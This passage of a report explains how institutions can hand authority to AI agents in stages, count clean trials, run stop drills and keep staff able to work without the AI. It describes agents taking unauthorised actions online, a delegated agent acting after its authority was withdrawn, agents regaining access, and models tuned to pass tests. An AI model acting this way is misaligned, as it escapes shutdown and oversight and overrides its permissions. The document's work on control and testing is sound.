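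If the nurse does not answer a fire alert, unlocking the door is the safer default because she may already be dealing with a fire. But she may also be helping a patient in the bathroom. If the camera gives one false alert a week and she misses a fifth of them, the door will open needlessly about ten times a year. The hospital can accept this only if patients can get no further than the next corridor and another member of staff goes there at once.

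The same default could be wrong on a psychiatric ward where a patient might go straight out and harm themselves. The hospital could instead keep the door locked until a detector or staff member confirms the fire, and always have someone on the ward who can open it by hand. That costs more than a camera, but the hospital would not have to rely on a timer to choose between the two dangers.

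## Testing before handover and staying able to run without the AI

The times and error rates in the invented hospital's plan were assumptions. A real hospital would have to measure them before giving a system any authority, and it would need staff who can still do the work when the system is off.

### Handing over in stages

An institution can hand over each action in stages and require specific evidence before moving to the next stage. The table shows how a hospital might do this for an agent that isolates computers.

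| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to advance | Sign that sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Responds to invented attacks on a copy of the network | It stays within its operating limits in every run, and wrong isolations are rare enough to tolerate | It finds a way to take an action that nobody had listed; designers revise the limits |
| Running in parallel | Reads live alarms and records what it would have done, without acting or showing staff | Over several months, later investigation proves it right at least as often as the staff, at night as well as by day | It misses an attack that staff caught |
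| Advice only | Recommends an action to staff | Staff decide faster than before and make no more mistakes | Staff accept planted wrong advice more often than they make the same mistake unaided |
| Action with approval | Acts once a person agrees | Reviewers answer in time, and their catch rate on planted errors is high enough for the costs involved | Reviewers approve requests faster than anyone could read them |
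| Action under veto | Announces an action and takes it unless someone objects | Every shift notices and reverses planted wrong actions before they would do harm | A wrong action lasts longer than the service can tolerate |
| Automatic action | Acts within preset limits | To stay at this stage, it passes regular checks on a sample of its actions, and staff can still stop it | It exceeds a limit, false alarms increase, or a stop drill fails |

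Running the agent in parallel with the staff gives the fairest comparison because neither influences the other. Once staff can see the agent's advice, their agreement is weaker evidence that the advice is right, as the Microsoft phishing experiment suggests. The hospital could keep hiding the advice on one alarm in ten so that it always has some independent decisions to compare.

But a parallel run can't show what the agent's actions would have done. When the agent only records that it would have isolated a server, the server keeps running and nobody learns which wards depended on it. So the hospital also has to actually isolate some machines, starting with unimportant ones during planned maintenance.

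During the approval stage, good reviewers can make the agent look safer than it is. If it proposes 1,000 isolations and reviewers correctly reject 30, those 30 never happen, but the agent was still wrong at least 3% of the time. That error rate matters more once reviewers no longer approve each action.

Some actions should never reach the last stage, and some can't go through every stage in live use. If an action must happen within seconds, approval would come too late in a real emergency, so staff can only try the approval stage in an exercise. Before it starts, the hospital should write down which warning signs would mean going back to an earlier stage, and let someone other than the project's manager decide whether to go back. Officials whose performance reviews depend on adopting AI quickly, as in the UAE, have a reason to explain away warning signs.

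### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the agent makes no mistakes in n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians take the 95% upper bound to be the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Completing 3,000 trials without a failure therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above 1 in 1,000.

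| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time needed at five crises a year |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10 | About 30 | 6 years |
| More than 1 in 100 | About 300 | 60 years |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 600 years |

A single failure raises the last requirement from 3,000 trials to about 4,700. An institution that faces five real crises a year would have 50 after a decade. Even if the agent handled all 50 correctly, its true failure rate could be as high as 6%.

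Ordinary alarms accumulate much faster. A hospital with 20 a day would have 3,000 in five months, enough for a useful estimate of how often the agent would isolate a healthy computer. But almost all of them would come from ordinary days, so they would reveal little about how the agent behaves during a real attack. The hospital should count ordinary alarms and real attacks separately, because a supplier who reports 3,000 correct decisions may have seen only two or three attacks.

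The hospital can also reduce the number of trials it needs by limiting the damage the agent can do. If the agent can isolate at most 20 office laptops for four hours, a failure rate of 1 in 20 may be tolerable, and about 60 trials without a failure would support that rate. The hospital could not realistically see enough crises to show that the agent is safe enough to isolate the medication server without limits, so in rare emergencies much of the safety has to come from the operating limits.

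### What simulation adds

A simulator can run 3,000 attacks in a weekend, including ones too dangerous to stage on a working network. The testers also know the right answer each time, which they often don't after a real alarm. But the 3/n rule assumes independent trials. If engineers write 30 attack scenarios and make 100 slightly different versions of each, the agent may handle all 100 versions the same way. A common formula for the effective number of trials is:

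effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each scenario, and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 1, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to only 30 independent runs, enough to rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces them to the equivalent of about 275, enough to rule out rates above about 1 in 90.

The result also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If 2,900 of the runs are easy and 100 involve an intruder already on a ward computer, a perfect score shows only that the agent fails less than about 3% of the time in the harder cases. Simulated tests leave out situations their designers didn't think of.

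Strictly, trial results apply only to the version tested, so the count of trials restarts at zero after each model update. If the supplier updates the model every three months, a hospital with five crises a year will see about one crisis per version. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, also recommends a new assessment whenever an agent gains a tool or a permission, or when its owners change how it delegates work.

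A small update to a product with a long clean record is probably less risky than a new product, but nobody knows how much of the old record applies to the new version. The hospital can keep its recorded alarms and simulated attacks and run each new version through them before release. It should keep some of them secret from the supplier, who might otherwise tune the model to pass. The new version could then run in parallel for a few weeks before the hospital gives it the old version's authority.

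### The stop drill

Each stage depends on being able to stop the agent, so the hospital has to test that too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this test a "stand-down drill". The organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are inactive. The article argues that the agents must be working together during the drill, because the Hugging Face attack showed that tests of single agents can miss what a group can do.

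A shutdown test has to cover more than one switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so switching off one server may not stop them. In an example from Eurasia Review, an operator withdraws a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but another agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps changing shipments through a separate service. A hospital agent could also leave a process running, such as a scheduled job that isolates any computer that misses an update.

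The hospital could run the drill as follows:

1. Start a realistic attack exercise and wait until the agent has several helper agents running and commands queued.
2. Have the person on shift order it to stop. They may know that a drill is due that month, but not when.
3. Check every account, open connection, helper agent and scheduled job in the records of the login server and network equipment. The agent's own report doesn't count.
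4. Try the agent's old passwords and keys, and wait past the next scheduled job to see whether any access returns.
5. Have staff continue the service without the AI until they have completed at least one shift change.
6. Have the named person restart the agent, then check that it has only its approved permissions.

An AI agent may regain access if staff or software withdraw it in the wrong order. NHIMG, an industry site about machine accounts, recommends first stopping the system from issuing new access tokens, the temporary digital keys that agents use, and then ending open sessions, disabling accounts and removing any links that could restore access. If the sessions ended first, an agent could request a new token and reconnect.

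Observers should record:

- the time from the order to the last action by any agent;
- the time until the last permission stopped working;
- any commands carried out after the order, and any processes that weren't on the hospital's list;
- the time until a person confirmed control;
- delays and mistakes in the work that staff did by hand;
- the model version, the tools and permissions it had, the workload, and who was on duty.

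Test reports should give the slowest stop time as well as the average. If nine stops take 2 minutes each and a tenth takes 22, the average is only 4 minutes, but where harm begins after 10 minutes, one stop in ten is too slow.

The 3/n rule also applies to stop drills. Twelve drills without a failure over three years would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 22%. The hospital can't hold 300 full drills, but it can have software withdraw a test agent's access every night and check the result, for about 300 trials in ten months. Because these trials would be similar, they would provide less evidence than 300 trials in different situations, and the staff would still need full drills.

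A recent incident gives some idea of how long it takes to stop an AI system. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents in a cyber evaluation, running with the developers' cyber safeguards off, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. According to Eurasia Review, the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Specialists did this work. If a lone night technician also took an hour, the wards would have reached the end of the 60 minutes for which their printed medication lists were safe.

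### What it takes to run by hand

Stopping the AI is useful only if something else can do its work. Usually that will be conventional automation, but an attack may disable the ordinary computers too. The following cases did not involve AI agents, but they show what institutions needed when they lost far more than an agent.

On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of systems at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) explains that the attackers also disabled the devices that let control rooms operate the breakers remotely, and scheduled the phone systems' backup power to switch off. The companies sent engineers to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and everyone had power again within six hours.

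Normal operation took much longer to restore. More than two months later, the companies still couldn't operate the breakers remotely and were running the substations manually. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC and the security training organisation SANS, rates the effect on Ukraine's power system as low but notes that the companies probably saw it as critical. SANS warned that utilities that rely more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems manually.

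A utility can estimate how long it would take to restore power manually from the number of crews it could send. One of the Ukrainian companies lost 30 substations. If each takes half an hour to restore, including travel, five crews would need three hours and two crews would need seven and a half. The crews also need breakers they can operate on site and a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the network.

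Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium and energy company, had to manage without its usual computer systems for longer after an attack encrypted its files on 19 March 2019. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, a Hydro manager says that most of the group worked for six to eight weeks as if it had thrown out its computers and phones. Most factories could still run their machines, but they had lost their order books and customer lists. According to Hydro, the worst-hit division, which shapes aluminium into finished profiles, ran at about half its normal capacity several days after the attack.

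A plant in Belgium escaped most of this because its sales manager distrusted the IT system and printed every order on Mondays. At other plants, employees searched wastepaper baskets for customer details. Hydro had automated some machines so thoroughly that nobody on the staff had ever run them manually, and retired workers came back to help. The company later concluded that it had removed too many manual controls.

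Hydro puts the total cost at around 800 million Norwegian kroner. BTW Media's *Norsk Hydro manual recovery became part of the control record* reports a lower estimate of 650–750 million from the company's 2019 accounts, and insurance payments of 712 million over two years. These figures include lost sales and repairs to the computer systems, so they overstate the cost of working by hand. They may also leave out much of the strain on employees.

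The University of Mississippi Medical Center, the state's largest public medical system, is a more recent case. After a cyberattack in February 2026, its staff worked on paper for nine days without Wi-Fi or phone lines, some for the first time in their careers, according to Winona Times' *UMMC revenue tumbled after February cyberattack*. The hospitals and emergency departments stayed open, but all 35 clinics closed and about 650 operations were postponed. Operating revenue that month was $34.2 million below the budgeted $194.1 million, though managers expected to recover some of the shortfall as staff entered the paper records and patients had their postponed operations.

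The centre had prepared for this by having its doctors practise working without computers, according to Lyngaas's *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi* (2026). The drills may have helped keep the emergency departments open, but they couldn't replace the capacity that the clinics lost. The centre's head also said that some of her colleagues had been there long enough to remember treating patients with pen and paper, Associated Press' *Mississippi hospital system closes all clinics after ransomware attack* (2026) reports. After more than 100 Romanian hospitals went offline in February 2024, doctors there also pointed to their past experience of working on paper, according to Business Today's *No screens, no systems*. Most of those hospitals were back online within five days, but staff spent weeks copying paper records into the computers. As staff with this experience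 retire, hospitals will lose a fallback they have had for free.

Romania's national water authority, which runs dams and flood defences, had much less trouble when ransomware hit about 1,000 of its computer systems in December 2025. Staff at each site operate the water structures locally and dispatchers coordinate them by voice, so water management continued as normal, according to teiss' *Romania's national water authority hit by ransomware attack affecting about 1000 systems*. The authority has to pay these people every day, even when remote control would work. An agency that brings in AI to replace its site staff should weigh the loss of this protection against the savings.

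### Whether people lose the skill

Hydro's employees had never run the machines by hand, so they had no manual skill to lose. Staff who already know how to do a task may get worse at it after an AI takes over part of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during the examination.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested for a loss of skill. In that study, published in August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues used records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall was 6 percentage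 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

The study had no comparison group and did not randomly assign patients to be examined before or after the change. The two groups of patients may have differed, or the season may have affected the results. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

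A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors did better while using AI but showed no clear gain or loss afterwards.

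Both results may be right. Pedersen and colleagues counted larger polyps of any kind instead of adenomas, and their estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with odds of finding one between 24% lower and 12% higher. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the final phase. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using the AI altogether, whereas the Polish centres kept using it routinely, so their doctors may have continued to rely on it. A control room that loses its AI for one night is more like the Polish centres.

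The evidence for control-room staff is less direct. The experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined tested how people cope when automation fails, not how a skill declines over years. Hydro's experience shows that a workforce can end up without a skill altogether. Someone who has forgotten a procedure may need only a refresher, while someone who never learned it needs a full course on the real equipment.

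### How often to practise

This evidence doesn't establish how often staff should practise. If the Polish decline was real and AI caused it, a skill can weaken within three months, which would make yearly practice look too rare. But spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from starting a pump or running a ward on paper. Practising every three months is a reasonable first guess, which an institution can adjust by timing its staff. It can try a longer interval if even the slowest crew finishes well within the time available, and should shorten the interval if any crew finishes late.

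The interval between exercises without the AI has to apply to each person. A utility with five crews that holds one exercise a quarter may report quarterly practice, but each crew practices only every 15 months. The records should therefore list who has run the equipment by hand and when, including the deputies and temporary staff who are more likely to be on duty over a holiday weekend.

Where the AI mainly saves money, a utility can switch it off for some ordinary shifts so that everyone gets practice working without it, much as the cooling trials alternated between the AI and the conventional controller. Doing this for one shift in ten gives up about a tenth of the savings, but it also lets the utility regularly compare how the plant performs with and without the AI. A hospital would have to be more careful about switching off a defensive agent, because an intruder who learned the schedule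 could wait for a shift when the agent was off. The hospital could choose the shifts at random, keep them secret until they begin, and put a second analyst on duty.
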